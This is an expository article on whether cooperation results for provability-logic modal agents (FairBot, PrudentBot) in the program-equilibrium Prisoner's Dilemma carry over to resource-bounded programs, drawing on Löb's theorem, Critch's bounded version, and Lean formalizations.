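# Do modal-agent cooperation results generalize beyond provability-logic agents?

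## What was proved about modal agents

Modal agents are idealized players of a two-player game. Each one receives the other's source code before play and chooses its action according to what it can prove about that code. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) defined these agents and proved that some of them cooperate in a game where standard game theory predicts that both sides defect. The proofs rely on provability logic, which treats "it is provable that" as an operator, and they assume that an agent can search through all proofs of any length, which no real program can do. Researchers have only partly determined which of the results hold for programs with limited resources or for other kinds of agents.

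### Program games and the exact-copy program

The game is the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose, once and independently, to cooperate (C) or defect (D). With typical payoffs, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting earns a player one point more than cooperating, whatever the other player does, so two players who each maximize their own payoff get 1 each, although both would prefer 3.

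In a program game, each player submits a program instead of choosing an action directly. The program reads the other program's source code and then outputs C or D. This alters the incentives, because a player who switches programs may also change what the opponent's program does. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player gains by submitting a different program. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term in 2004, but in the 1980s Ken Binmore was already considering players that exchange their Gödel numbers, the numbers that encode their programs.

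The simplest cooperative equilibrium uses a program that Barasz and colleagues call CliqueBot. It compares the opponent's source code with its own, cooperates if they are identical, and defects otherwise. Two CliqueBots therefore cooperate and earn 3 each. If one player switches to any other program, CliqueBot defects and that player earns at most 1, so the pair is a program equilibrium (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026, *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*). CliqueBot is also unexploitable, meaning that it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

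CliqueBot's weakness is that it tests the text of the other program, not what that program does. One extra comment in the code is enough to turn cooperation into defection. *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, a shorter workshop version of the 2014 paper by LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, recounts that J. V. Howard and R. Preston McAfee independently invented CliqueBot in the 1980s. Howard wrote it in BASIC, and McAfee gave it as a formula of recursion theory. The two programs embody the same strategy but would defect against each other because their text differs.

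A list of approved opponents helps only with programs its author foresaw. A program could instead run its opponent's code to see what it does, but if both programs try this, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither halts.

### Löb's theorem and FairBot

FairBot looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates with it, instead of comparing texts. The proof must be in Peano Arithmetic (PA, the standard axioms for the natural numbers). FairBot cooperates if such a proof exists and defects otherwise. PA can express statements about programs and proofs because numbers can encode both, and a standard construction lets FairBot's code refer to itself. If PA is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true, then FairBot is unexploitable, because it cooperates only with opponents that cooperate with it.

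What FairBot does against a copy of itself is harder to see. If both cooperate, a proof of that fact might exist and justify the cooperation. If both defect, there is no proof to find, and the defection looks justified too. A theorem that M. H. Löb published in 1955 decides between the two. Write □p for the arithmetical statement "p is provable in PA". Löb's theorem is then:

If PA proves □p → p, then PA proves p.

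Löb's theorem implies that PA proves □p → p ("if p is provable, then p") only for statements p that it proves anyway. Anyone who accepts that PA is sound accepts □p → p for every p, which can make the condition look easy to meet, but accepting PA's soundness is different from proving it inside PA.

Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which no consistent system of this kind proves its own consistency. Suppose PA proves □p → p, and add ¬p to PA as an axiom. The enlarged system then proves ¬□p, which means that PA does not prove p. PA does not prove p exactly when the enlarged system is consistent, so the enlarged system proves its own consistency and, by Gödel's theorem, is inconsistent. PA therefore refutes ¬p, and so proves p.

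Now take two separately written FairBots, FairBot₁ and FairBot₂. Let A be the statement that FairBot₁ cooperates with FairBot₂, and B the statement that FairBot₂ cooperates with FairBot₁. The proof by Barasz and colleagues runs as follows, with every line provable in PA:

1. □A → B and □B → A. Each FairBot cooperates if there is a proof that the other does, as its code shows.
2. (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B). This joins the two implications.
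3. □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B). A proof of a conjunction yields a proof of each half.
4. □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B). This chains lines 3 and 2.
5. A ∧ B. This is Löb's theorem applied to line 4.

Two copies of FairBot cooperate with each other, and no infinite regress of proofs about proofs is needed. Vladimir Slepnev, then a Google engineer, first proved that they cooperate. *Robust Cooperation* (2014), a history of the result from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), begins with a model that Slepnev posted in December 2011. The wider theory came out of a MIRI workshop in April 2013.

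The five-line argument does not depend on the two FairBots having the same code. FairBots written in different programming languages cooperate, and so do FairBots that search for proofs in different formal systems, as long as the systems share a core strong enough to carry out the argument. In an extreme case given by Barasz and colleagues, a FairBot whose system includes the false axiom that PA is inconsistent still cooperates with one whose system includes the axiom that PA is consistent.

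Whether two copies of an agent cooperate here depends on which action the agent takes when it finds a proof. FairBot cooperates if it proves that its opponent cooperates and defects by default, so two copies cooperate. By the same argument, an agent that defects exactly when it proves that its opponent defects would defect against its own copy.

### What makes an agent modal

FairBot belongs to a larger family of agents whose behavior can be described in Gödel–Löb provability logic (GL), which is propositional logic with the box added. *A primer on provability logic* explains that GL's theorems are exactly the formulas that PA proves whichever arithmetical statements replace the variables. One can therefore use short formulas to reason about many agents at once, without the details of their code.

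An agent X is a modal agent if there are a GL formula φ and a fixed list of simpler modal agents Y₁, …, Yₙ such that, for every opponent Z, PA proves

[X(Z) = C] ↔ φ([Z(X) = C], [Z(Y₁) = C], …, [Z(Yₙ) = C]).

Here [X(Z) = C] means "X cooperates with Z", so the formula may refer to what the opponent does against X and against the listed third parties. "Simpler" means lower in rank. An agent that consults no third parties has rank 0, and each agent may consult only agents of lower rank, so the definitions cannot be circular. FairBot has rank 0 and the formula □p, where p stands for "the opponent cooperates with me". CooperateBot, which always cooperates, has the constant formula ⊤ (true), and DefectBot, which always defects, has the constant formula ⊥ (false).

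Every variable in φ must also occur inside a box, so a modal agent can respond to what is provable about its opponent's actions but not to the actions themselves. Without this condition, the agents' definitions may fail to determine what they do. For example, two agents that each copy the other's action could consistently both cooperate or both defect. If one copies and the other does the opposite, no outcome is consistent.

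With the boxes in place, the definitions of X and Y always have exactly one solution. X's action against Y depends on what is provable about Y's action against X, which in turn depends on what is provable about X's action. Substituting one definition into the other gives an equation of the form p ↔ F(p), in which every p on the right-hand side stands inside a box. The fixed-point theorem of GL guarantees that such an equation has a solution and gives a method for writing it down. A companion theorem shows that the solution is unique, in the sense that if PA proves that two statements both satisfy the equation, it also proves them equivalent. The two agents' formulas, together with those of any third parties, therefore determine what the agents do, regardless of any other feature of their source code.

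The same holds for a modal agent X's response to opponents that are not modal. If PA proves that Y and Z act alike against every agent, then each statement about Y in X's formula is provably equivalent to the matching statement about Z. GL allows provable equivalents to be exchanged even inside a box, so X must treat Y and Z alike. CliqueBot is not a modal agent, because it can treat two such opponents differently. If we rewrite its code so that the text changes but the new program still compares its opponents with the original CliqueBot, the two versions act identically against everyone, yet CliqueBot cooperates with the original and defects against the rewritten one.

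### Computing an outcome on a chain of worlds

GL also gives a way to calculate what two modal agents do without searching for proofs. It uses a row of "worlds" numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, and each formula is true or false at each world. "And", "or" and "not" have their usual meaning within a world, while □p is true at world n exactly when p is true at every world below n. No world is below world 0, so every boxed statement is true there, including □⊥, which means "PA proves a contradiction". World 0 corresponds to the possibility that PA is inconsistent, which PA itself cannot rule out.

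In a match between two modal agents, if the statement that an agent cooperates is true at every world in the chain, then PA proves it. The statement's truth value changes only finitely many times along the chain, and the value it keeps from some world onward determines whether the agent actually cooperates.

FairBot₁ and FairBot₂ satisfy A ↔ □B and B ↔ □A. At world 0, both boxes are true because there are no earlier worlds to check, so A and B are true. At world 1, □A and □B are true because A and B are true at world 0, so A and B are true again. The same reasoning applies at every later world. The FairBots therefore cooperate, and PA proves it, in agreement with the argument from Löb's theorem. The outcome is unique because the boxes make the values at each world depend only on earlier worlds.

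FairBot defects against DefectBot, but PA does not prove that it does. "DefectBot cooperates" is false at every world, so "FairBot cooperates with DefectBot" has the same values as □⊥, which is true at world 0 and false from world 1 on. Because the sentence is true at world 0, PA does not prove its negation. To prove that FairBot defects, PA would have to prove that FairBot's search finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates, and hence that PA is consistent.

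The method is mechanical, and two members of the 2014 team, Barasz and Marcello Herreshoff, wrote a program that applies it to pairs of modal agents. Deciding what GL proves can take a lot of computation in the worst case (the problem is PSPACE-complete), but the program was fast enough to verify the examples in the paper.

### PrudentBot

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, even though defecting would earn it 4 points instead of 3 at no risk. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a defect, not kindness. Many things "cooperate" regardless of what anyone does. Their facetious example is a cold virus that does not mutate into something worse, which nobody feels obliged to repay by infecting friends.

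PrudentBot is their improvement. It cooperates exactly when two conditions hold: PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot, and PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot. PA+1 is PA with the additional axiom ¬□⊥, which states that PA is consistent. PA+2 adds the consistency of PA+1, and so on up. In GL, with p for "the opponent cooperates with me" and q for "the opponent cooperates with DefectBot", PrudentBot's formula is

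□p ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬q).

On the chain, proof in PA+1 means truth at every world except world 0. The half of the formula that concerns DefectBot is therefore true at world n when q is false at all the worlds from 1 to n − 1. This gives the following moves for the agent named first in each match:

| Match | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 and later | Actual move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot against FairBot | C | C | C | C |
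| FairBot against DefectBot | C | D | D | D |
| PrudentBot against DefectBot | C | D | D | D |
| PrudentBot against CooperateBot | C | C | D | D |
| PrudentBot against FairBot | C | C | C | C |
| PrudentBot against PrudentBot | C | C | C | C |

PrudentBot thus cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and it defects against both DefectBot and CooperateBot. Like FairBot, it is unexploitable because it never cooperates without a proof that its opponent cooperates. A pair of PrudentBots is also stable in the way a pair of CliqueBots is, because an agent that defects against PrudentBot faces defection in return and gets 1, while one that cooperates gets at most 3.

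The table also shows why PrudentBot needs PA+1. FairBot and PrudentBot both defect against DefectBot only because their searches find nothing, and at world 0 both rows read C, so PA alone cannot prove that either of them defects. If PrudentBot searched for that proof in PA, it would fail and defect against FairBot and its own copy. PA+1 adds one axiom, which rules out world 0. A stronger system, higher in the tower, would also work and would let PrudentBot cooperate with more opponents without becoming exploitable.

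Barasz and colleagues proved that if PA proves that a modal agent X of rank 0 cooperates with FairBot, then PA also proves that X cooperates with CooperateBot. A rank-0 agent doesn't consider how its opponent treats third parties, so X's formula has a single input, the opponent's action toward X. Against CooperateBot, this input is always ⊤. Against FairBot, it is the statement □[X(FairBot) = C], which PA proves once it proves that X cooperates with FairBot. The two inputs are then provably equivalent, so X must respond to both in the same way. An agent can distinguish the two opponents by checking how each treats DefectBot.

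### From idealized agents to programs

These theorems are well established for the agents they describe. The original team ran its own computer check, and Duclaux and colleagues report that Berns (2026) has formalized the modal agents in Lean 4, a language in which a computer verifies each step of a proof. But the agents are formulas of arithmetic whose actions depend on whether a proof of any length exists. Andrew Critch objected in *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 3* that they are "not actually algorithms" but non-computable functions.

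In 2014 Barasz and colleagues wrote that all their tools have "equivalently useful bounded versions", and that with the right parameters every theorem in their paper would hold for real algorithms. They based this on existing variants of Löb's theorem for bounded proof lengths. They described a bounded version of FairBot, which checks all proofs up to some sufficiently large length N, but did not describe one for PrudentBot. A revised version of the paper appeared in April 2021, with a comment on its public record that bounded analogues of the results "have yet to be proved".

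That comment was too sweeping for FairBot, because Critch (2016) had already proved a form of Löb's theorem for limited proof lengths and used it to obtain cooperation. A new theorem was needed because the code of a bounded FairBot guarantees only that it cooperates if a *short* proof of cooperation exists, which is weaker than the premise □p → p that Löb's original theorem requires. PrudentBot is harder to bound, because to cooperate with FairBot it must also prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. This requires proving that FairBot's search for a proof of DefectBot's cooperation fails. In the unbounded setting the axiom ¬□⊥ is enough for that, but a bounded PrudentBot must find a proof, within its own length limit, that FairBot's long search finds nothing.

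## FairBot with a limited proof length

A program on a real computer has to stop searching for proofs at some point, so Löb's original theorem does not apply to it. In *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 3*, Critch considered a FairBot that checks only proofs of up to 10^100 symbols. If the shortest proof that its copy cooperates with it were one symbol over the limit, FairBot would miss the proof and defect. The five-line argument for unbounded FairBots does not rule this out, because it combines proofs freely and each combination produces a longer proof.

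Let FairBot_k be the version of FairBot that checks only proofs of at most k symbols. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, call this program DUPOC, for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation".

Two copies of FairBot_k cooperate when their proof budgets are large enough, but defect when the budgets are very small. A proof is at least as long as the sentence it proves, and a budget of ten symbols, for example, is too small even to state that a program cooperates. Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science students and faculty over several talks what the two copies would do. After five minutes of discussion, around 95% predicted that both would defect, whatever the budget. Defection seems likely because each copy cooperates only after proving that the other does, which seems to require an endless chain of proofs about proofs. Both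 searches would then use up their budgets and find nothing.

### The parametric bounded Löb theorem

Critch circulated a proof in February 2016 and published the journal version, *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem*, in 2019 (Critch, 2019). The next post in the blog series, *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4*, says several people had told Critch they expected bounded agents to cooperate, but Critch had never seen a satisfactory proof. The logician Pavel Pudlák had already studied bounded statements of consistency, but his results did not quite apply because statements about these agents often mention the proof length itself.

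Changing the proof budget k changes the program, so "FairBot_k cooperates with its copy" is a different sentence for each k and needs its own proof. Raising the budget until a fixed sentence's proof fits therefore does not work. The theorem instead treats the whole family of sentences at once, with k as a parameter.

Let S be a proof system that extends PA, let p[k] be a formula with the single free variable k, and let f be an increasing computable function. Write lg for the logarithm to base 2. If S proves, for some k₁,

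for all k > k₁: □_f(k) p[k] → p[k],

then there is a number k₂ such that S proves

for all k > k₂: p[k].

The premise covers only proofs of up to f(k) symbols, so f has to grow fast enough. If the work needed to check a proof inside S is proportional to the proof's length, f must eventually exceed every constant multiple of lg k. If checking takes more work, f must grow faster.

Critch and colleagues use a looser growth condition, which requires only that f eventually exceed *some* positive multiple of lg k. This condition is too weak. Suppose p[k] is the false statement "k ≠ k", with k written out in binary, and let f(k) be half of lg k. Then p[k] is too long to have a proof within the limit, so the theorem's premise is trivially true and the theorem would imply p[k], which is false. The error doesn't affect their results, which use f(k) = k or about k/2.

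For two copies of FairBot_k, let p[k] be "FairBot_k cooperates with its copy" and let f(k) = k. FairBot_k is written to cooperate whenever a proof of p[k] with at most k symbols exists, so the theorem's premise holds. The theorem then implies that the copies cooperate for all k above some threshold.

The theorem applies to any statement p[k] that a short proof of p[k] would make true, including statements about defection. CUPOD is the bounded agent that cooperates unless it proves that its opponent defects. By the theorem, two copies of CUPOD defect against each other once their budget is large enough, as their unbounded counterparts do. Critch and colleagues also apply the theorem to a randomized FairBot, which cooperates with probability q if it proves that its opponent cooperates with at least that probability. If q is at least 0.5 and the budget is large, two copies both cooperate with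 probability at least 2q − 1.

### Why the proof fits within the budget

The proof follows the standard proof of Löb's theorem but keeps account of lengths. Three costs matter:

- Combining a proof of φ with a proof of φ → χ gives a proof of χ. Its length is roughly the sum of the two, plus the symbols needed to write out χ.
- A general proof that φ[k] holds for all k, with N symbols, gives a proof of φ[k] for any particular k. This adds a multiple of lg k symbols, because a binary numeral for k has about lg k digits.
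- If φ has a proof of ℓ symbols, S can prove that such a proof exists by checking it step by step. Write e(ℓ) for the length of this second proof.

Take the case of FairBot_k, and let g be a length between lg k and k, such as (lg k)². The argument then runs as follows, entirely inside S:

1. Gödel's method of self-reference, applied with a parameter, yields a formula ψ[k] that is provably equivalent to □_g ψ[k] → p[k]. In words, ψ[k] states that if ψ[k] itself has a proof of at most g symbols, then the FairBots cooperate.
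2. Suppose ψ[k] does have a proof of at most g symbols. Combining it with the equivalence in line 1 gives a proof of □_g ψ[k] → p[k], at an extra cost of a multiple of lg k.
3. On the same supposition, □_g ψ[k] has a proof of about e(g) symbols.
4. Lines 2 and 3 together give a proof of p[k] with about g + e(g) symbols, plus a multiple of lg k. For large k this total is less than k, so FairBot_k finds a proof and p[k] is true.
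5. The supposition therefore implies p[k]. This implication is exactly what ψ[k] states, so S has proved ψ[k] for all large k.
6. The proof in line 5 is a single string of fixed length N. Adapting it to a particular k adds only a multiple of lg k, so for large k the result has fewer than g symbols. The supposition in line 2 is therefore true, and p[k] follows.

ψ[k] avoids an infinite regress of proofs about proofs by referring to itself. Line 6 also shows why the final proof fits within the length limit k. Like the proof of ψ[k], the general proof of cooperation has a fixed length, and adapting it to a particular k adds only a constant multiple of lg k, so the total stays below k once k is large enough.

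Lines 4 and 6 both compare lengths "for large k", and S must be able to prove these comparisons. This is easy when f(k) = k, but some computable functions grow fast enough without S being able to prove that they do.

### Different programs and different budgets

Two identical programs with equal budgets could also cooperate by comparing their code, as CliqueBot does. Critch's second theorem covers programs that differ. According to *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4*, FairBot_m and FairBot_n cooperate for all m and n past some threshold if each one's budget includes an added allowance for its opponent's size.

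Without the allowance, a large difference between the budgets prevents cooperation. The code of FairBot_n contains the number n, which has about lg n binary digits. If n is greater than 2^m, any sentence that spells out this code has more than m symbols, so FairBot_m cannot prove it within its budget.

Critch states the theorem for a broad class of agents, which he calls G-fair. Let G be an increasing function and |Z| the length of an opponent Z's source code. A family of agents A_k is G-fair if S proves, for every budget k and every opponent Z,

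□_b [Z(A_k) = C] → [A_k(Z) = C], where b = k + G(|Z|).

A_k cooperates with any opponent Z whose cooperation has a proof of at most k + G(|Z|) symbols. If G grows fast enough, for any two G-fair families A and B there is a threshold r such that A_m and B_n cooperate with each other whenever m and n both exceed r. The one-parameter theorem is enough to prove this, because a single number can encode the pair (m, n).

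For example, suppose that the effort of checking a proof is proportional to its length. Then f(k) = (lg k)² meets the growth condition, and G(ℓ) = 7ℓ² is a large enough allowance. Against an opponent with 1,000 characters of code, an agent has to search through proofs up to 7 million characters longer than its basic budget k, or 1,400 extra pages at 5,000 characters per page. The basic budget must also exceed r, which the theorem does not specify.

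G-fairness doesn't restrict how an agent reaches its decision or what it does when no short proof exists. The two families can have different authors and use different programming languages. CooperateBot is also G-fair, because it always cooperates, so a G-fair agent can be exploitable, although FairBot_k is not. The theorem doesn't cover PrudentBot, because PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot, whose cooperation is very easy to prove.

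### Could the threshold be a nonstandard number?

Five months after the preprint appeared, Stevens (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Version of Löb's Theorem*, accepted that the theorem might be correct but doubted that programmers could learn anything useful from it. The axioms of PA hold for the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, but they also hold in "nonstandard models", which add elements larger than every ordinary number. An agent reasoning from these axioms cannot determine which model it is working in, so Stevens argued that the threshold might be one of these extra elements.

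The proofs could also be nonstandard. If each statement in a chain implies the next, and K is a nonstandard number, then a derivation that runs through K links counts as a proof within the model, although it is infinitely long from outside the model. If cooperation required a nonstandard budget, every budget a programmer could choose would be too small, and the FairBots would defect in practice.

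The objection misplaces the threshold, which is fixed outside S. Critch's theorem says that there is an ordinary number k₂ for which S proves "p[k] for all k > k₂". This is stronger than saying that S proves "there is a threshold", which would leave open what "number" means inside S. k₂ comes from adding up the lengths of finitely many finite proofs, and it appears in the sentence as a string of digits that names the same ordinary number in every model. If S is sound, its theorems are true of the ordinary numbers, so the FairBots cooperate at every ordinary budget above k₂.

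The argument for FairBot_k does not even need soundness, because the program searches through strings and does not work inside a model. Adapting the general proof to a particular k produces an actual finite string of symbols. Once k exceeds the length of that string, FairBot_k finds it and cooperates.

Critch's 2019 article does not cite Stevens. Duclaux and colleagues settle the point for one specific system with a formal proof in Lean. They prove that every theorem of their system is true of the ordinary numbers, and that "□_k p" is true exactly when a real derivation of p with at most k symbols exists.

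### The machine-checked theorem

A more serious gap concerned e(ℓ), the length of a proof that a proof of length ℓ exists. Critch and colleagues assumed that e(ℓ) is at most a constant times ℓ, reasoning that realistic proof systems can check proofs in linear time. They did not specify a proof system beyond listing such properties, so their result that bounded FairBots cooperate depended on this assumption.

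In November 2026, Duclaux and colleagues removed the assumption for a concrete system, PA with two added symbols for the actions C and D. A proof in this system is a tree of steps, and its length is the total number of symbols in all the steps, including formulas carried over from earlier ones. They proved that if a sentence has a proof of ℓ symbols, the system can prove that such a proof exists, using at most a number of symbols given by a polynomial in ℓ of degree 16. The system can also prove this general rule about itself, which line 3 of the argument requires.

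This part took up 96,000 of the roughly 159,000 lines of Lean code. Before it was added, Lean had confirmed that FairBot_k cooperates with its copy only under the assumption that the effort of checking is suitably bounded. Lean has now confirmed, without that assumption, that two copies of FairBot_k always cooperate when k is above some threshold. A polynomial bound is much weaker than a linear one, but it suffices because the argument requires checking only very short proofs, whose length is a power of lg k. The 16th power of such a length is still smaller than k when k is large enough.

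Duclaux and colleagues prove that the threshold exists but don't compute it, so its size is unknown. A rough calculation, which is not theirs, suggests the scale their bound allows. If all the constants in the bound are 1 and the proof to be checked has just lg k symbols, the bound is (lg k)^16. Apart from trivially small values of k, this is less than k only beyond about k = 2^108, or 3 × 10^32. The constants are invented and the polynomial is only an upper bound, so the true threshold could be far lower.

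The allowance of 7 million characters in the earlier example also depends on linear checking. If checking took ℓ^16 symbols, f would have to grow faster than (lg k)^16. An allowance of ℓ^16 would be 10^48 characters for an opponent with 1,000 characters of code.

Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, asks mathematicians to solve an open problem: given a proof of □P → P with k symbols, how long can the shortest proof of P be? A polynomial answer with explicit constants would turn the argument "from a possibility theorem into a budget". As a first case, Levine asks for an explicit threshold for two copies of FairBot_k in one particular system. This includes establishing "internal domination", which apparently means that the system itself proves the length comparisons.

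### Running the search

FairBot_k would be impractical to run even if the threshold were known. The version that Critch and colleagues wrote in Python generates strings in alphabetical order and tests whether each one is a proof. Python has 100 printable characters, so there are 10^100 strings of just 50 characters. The search always ends, but its running time grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Duclaux and colleagues call it "computationally impractical" and determine what their programs do by proving theorems about them instead of running them.

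The order of the search is not essential, however, because Critch's theorem guarantees that a short proof exists no matter when the program reaches it. Critch and colleagues point out that if both programs test the known proof of cooperation first, they finish "in a tiny fraction of a second". But the details of the proof depend on how both programs are written, so a list of ready-made proofs covers only the implementations its author had in mind. Programs that accept a wider variety of opponents need more time to verify them.

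Proof assistants such as HOL and Coq already use heuristics to find proofs. Critch and colleagues conjectured that, with such heuristics, two copies of FairBot_k could run on a retail computer and cooperate, and they listed building them as an open problem. Levine proposes a smaller experiment that would run the bounded search for two specific agents in a weak proof system and record the smallest k at which they cooperate.

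A better search order helps only if there is a proof to find. Against DefectBot, FairBot_k checks every string of up to k symbols before it defects, unless its designer gives it another way to show that the search will fail.

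## PrudentBot and other agents that rely on a failed search

Critch's theorem does not help with actions that an agent takes because its search finds nothing, such as FairBot's defection against DefectBot. A bounded PrudentBot has to prove that defection before it can cooperate with FairBot. It therefore needs a failure certificate, a proof that a given bounded search finds nothing, that fits within its own budget.

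### How long is a failure certificate?

When a search for a proof of up to k symbols fails, the proof system S can certify the failure by checking that no string of that length is the proof. With 100 printable characters, there are about 100^k such strings, so this certificate is far longer than k symbols. Shorter certificates may exist, but Duclaux and colleagues use a self-defeating program, AntiBot, to show that they don't always fit within k symbols.

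When AntiBot_k plays its own copy, it searches for a proof in S, at most k symbols long, that it defects. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise, so finding a proof would make the proved statement false. S is sound, so the search fails and AntiBot_k defects. "AntiBot_k defects" is therefore true but has no proof of k symbols or fewer. Because the code makes AntiBot_k defect whenever the search fails, adding a few lines to a certificate that the search fails would prove that AntiBot_k defects, so the certificate and those lines must together exceed k symbols.

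This argument doesn't settle the case that matters for PrudentBot. AntiBot_k searches for a proof of a sentence about itself, while FairBot_k, facing DefectBot, searches for a proof of the plainly false sentence "DefectBot cooperates". Con_S(n) is the statement that no proof in S of up to n symbols ends in a contradiction. S easily proves that DefectBot defects, so if FairBot_k's search succeeded, S would have a proof of a contradiction only slightly longer than k symbols. Conversely, a proof of a contradiction slightly shorter than k symbols would let S prove anything, including that DefectBot cooperates, within k symbols. A proof that FairBot_k's search fails must therefore be about as long as a proof of Con_S(k).

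### The bounded consistency problem

By Gödel's theorem, S cannot prove "for all n, Con_S(n)". It does prove Con_S(n) for each particular n, and Harvey Friedman asked in 1979 how long these proofs must be. Pudlák reviews the known bounds in *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (2016). Friedman showed that the shortest proof of Con_S(n) has at least n^ε symbols for some ε > 0.

The lower bound comes from a sentence much like AntiBot's, δ(n), which states "This sentence has no proof of n or fewer symbols". δ(n) is true, and all its proofs are longer than n symbols. If it had a proof of n symbols, S could verify that proof in e(n) symbols and so refute δ(n), which would give a contradiction in S of about n + e(n) symbols. A short argument therefore leads from Con_S(m), with m about n + e(n), to δ(n), so any proof of Con_S(m) must have roughly n symbols or more. If e(n) is a polynomial, n is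 at least a fixed power of m. With the degree-16 polynomial that Duclaux and colleagues proved for their system, this argument gives an ε of about 1/16.

Pudlák also found upper bounds. When S is PA or Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, Con_S(n) has proofs of length polynomial in n. These proofs work because a proof of n symbols can contain only formulas of limited complexity. S can define truth for such formulas, though not for all formulas at once, and can then show that every line of a short proof is true. For certain theories with finitely many axioms, and with a rule that lets a proof name an object known to exist, Pudlák improved the upper bound to a multiple of n and the lower bound to a multiple of n/log² n.

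These bounds do not determine whether S can prove Con_S(n) in about n symbols, which is the bounded consistency problem. Duclaux and colleagues know of no answer. Even a linear upper bound would not be enough for PrudentBot, because a program with a budget of k symbols cannot use a certificate of 2k symbols.

### PrudentBot with a single budget

Critch and colleagues asked in 2022 whether a bounded PrudentBot exists. Duclaux and colleagues answer that it does. They define PrudentBot_k as the program that runs both of PrudentBot's proof searches in S, limiting each to k symbols. The outcomes of some of its matches depend on whether the necessary certificates fit within k symbols. The table below lists PrudentBot_k's move first, and the results hold for all large k.

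| Opponent | If no certificate fits | If the certificates fit |
|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | D, C | D, C |
| DefectBot | D, D | D, D |
| FairBot_k | D, D | C, C |
| PrudentBot_k | D, D | C, C |
| CUPOD_k | D, C | D, D |

A bounded PrudentBot is not difficult to define, but it is still an open question whether the single-budget version cooperates with FairBot and with its own copy, as the 2014 agent does. If no certificate fits within the budget, it defects against both, like the unbounded variant that runs both of its checks in PA. Against CUPOD, PrudentBot does worse if the certificates fit, because CUPOD then proves that PrudentBot will defect, and so defects too.

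FairBot can face the same problem without PrudentBot. DBot, a program in the Lean library, runs its opponent against DefectBot and then does the opposite of what the opponent did. FairBot_k defects against DefectBot, so DBot cooperates with FairBot_k. But to prove that DBot will cooperate, FairBot_k would have to prove that its own search against DefectBot fails. If FairBot_k finds a proof within its budget, both cooperate. Otherwise, FairBot_k defects while DBot cooperates.

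Duclaux and colleagues analyzed all 78 pairings of twelve programs, including each program against its own copy. Lean confirms a definite outcome for 69 of them. For the other nine, it confirms only what the outcome would be under each possible answer to a question about proof length. All nine involve either FairBot_k or CIMCIC, another program that cooperates only after finding a proof. PrudentBot_k is not among the twelve, and six of its matches are also undecided. A separate Lean project, *Proving Your Way to Cooperation*, contains hand-written proofs of the outcomes for nine programs.

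Duclaux and colleagues also tested how much the undecided matches affect a population in which programs with higher payoffs spread. In a library of eight programs, two pairs were undecided. When no certificate fit, all 1,000 simulated populations reached full cooperation. When the certificates fit, 959 did, and the other 41 were still defecting when the simulation ended.

### A larger budget for the DefectBot check

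An obvious repair is to give PrudentBot two budgets: k for proving that its opponent cooperates with it, and a much larger K for proving that its opponent defects against DefectBot. This appears to work, though there seems to be no published proof. For an opponent FairBot_k, the argument inside S would run as follows:

1. Either there is a proof of up to k symbols that DefectBot cooperates with FairBot_k, or there is none.
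2. If there is one, S contains a contradiction only slightly longer than k. It then proves everything, including "FairBot_k defects against DefectBot", in not many more than k symbols.
3. If there is none, an exhaustive check of all strings of up to k symbols proves that FairBot_k's search fails, and hence that FairBot_k defects against DefectBot.
4. In both cases, the DefectBot check succeeds if K is large enough for the exhaustive check.

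S can prove this for all k without assuming its own consistency. To cooperate, PrudentBot then only needs a short proof that FairBot_k cooperates with it, so Critch's theorem gives mutual cooperation for large k, as it does for two FairBots. The same argument covers two copies of the repaired PrudentBot. To prove that its copy defects against DefectBot, PrudentBot only has to show that the copy's search with budget k fails, so K doesn't have to exceed itself.

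A K of 100^(2k) leaves enough room for the exhaustive check when k is large. The source code must write this number as a formula, because its digits would take more than k symbols and FairBot_k's proofs would be too short to mention its opponent. Pudlák's upper bound suggests that a polynomial K would be enough, provided that S can prove in general that his shorter certificates exist.

Duclaux and colleagues write that with budgets "there is no stronger system to move to, only a larger budget". That is true in their framework, where every program searches in S, but a designer could follow the 2014 approach and run the DefectBot check in S plus the axiom that S is consistent. Pudlák points out that a system that proves the consistency of S in general can prove each Con_S(n) in a number of symbols proportional to log n. A certificate for FairBot_k would then fit easily within k, and the rest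 of the argument would hold as before.

Both repairs have limits. K must exceed the length of the certificate for the opponent's budget, not just for PrudentBot's own. Against FairBot_m, the certificate has at least roughly m^ε symbols, so for any fixed K, PrudentBot defects once m is large enough, and FairBot_m defects in return. An opponent that searches in a stronger system is even harder to handle. *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (2017) recounts Pudlák's conjecture that S has no polynomial-length proofs of bounded consistency for the system formed by adding to S the axiom that S is consistent. A proof of conjectures of this kind would imply P ≠ NP, so finding one is unlikely to be easy.

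Barasz and colleagues had already described a similar limit for unbounded agents. Their WaitFairBot_N cooperates with X exactly when

¬□^(N+1)⊥ ∧ □(¬□^N⊥ → [X(WaitFairBot_N) = C]),

where □^N stands for N boxes in a row. They state that any modal agent which defects against DefectBot fails to reach mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot_N once N is large enough, but only hint at a proof. The chain of worlds gives a short one. □^N⊥ is true exactly at worlds 0 to N − 1, so WaitFairBot_N defects against everyone at worlds 0 to N. Let X be a modal agent that defects against DefectBot from some world onward, and choose N beyond that point. X's action at world N depends only on lower worlds, where WaitFairBot_N acts just like DefectBot, so X defects at world N. At every later world, WaitFairBot_N's condition requires X to have cooperated at world N, so WaitFairBot_N defects there too.

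Whatever system PrudentBot uses for its DefectBot check, it therefore fails to cooperate with some WaitFairBot_N.

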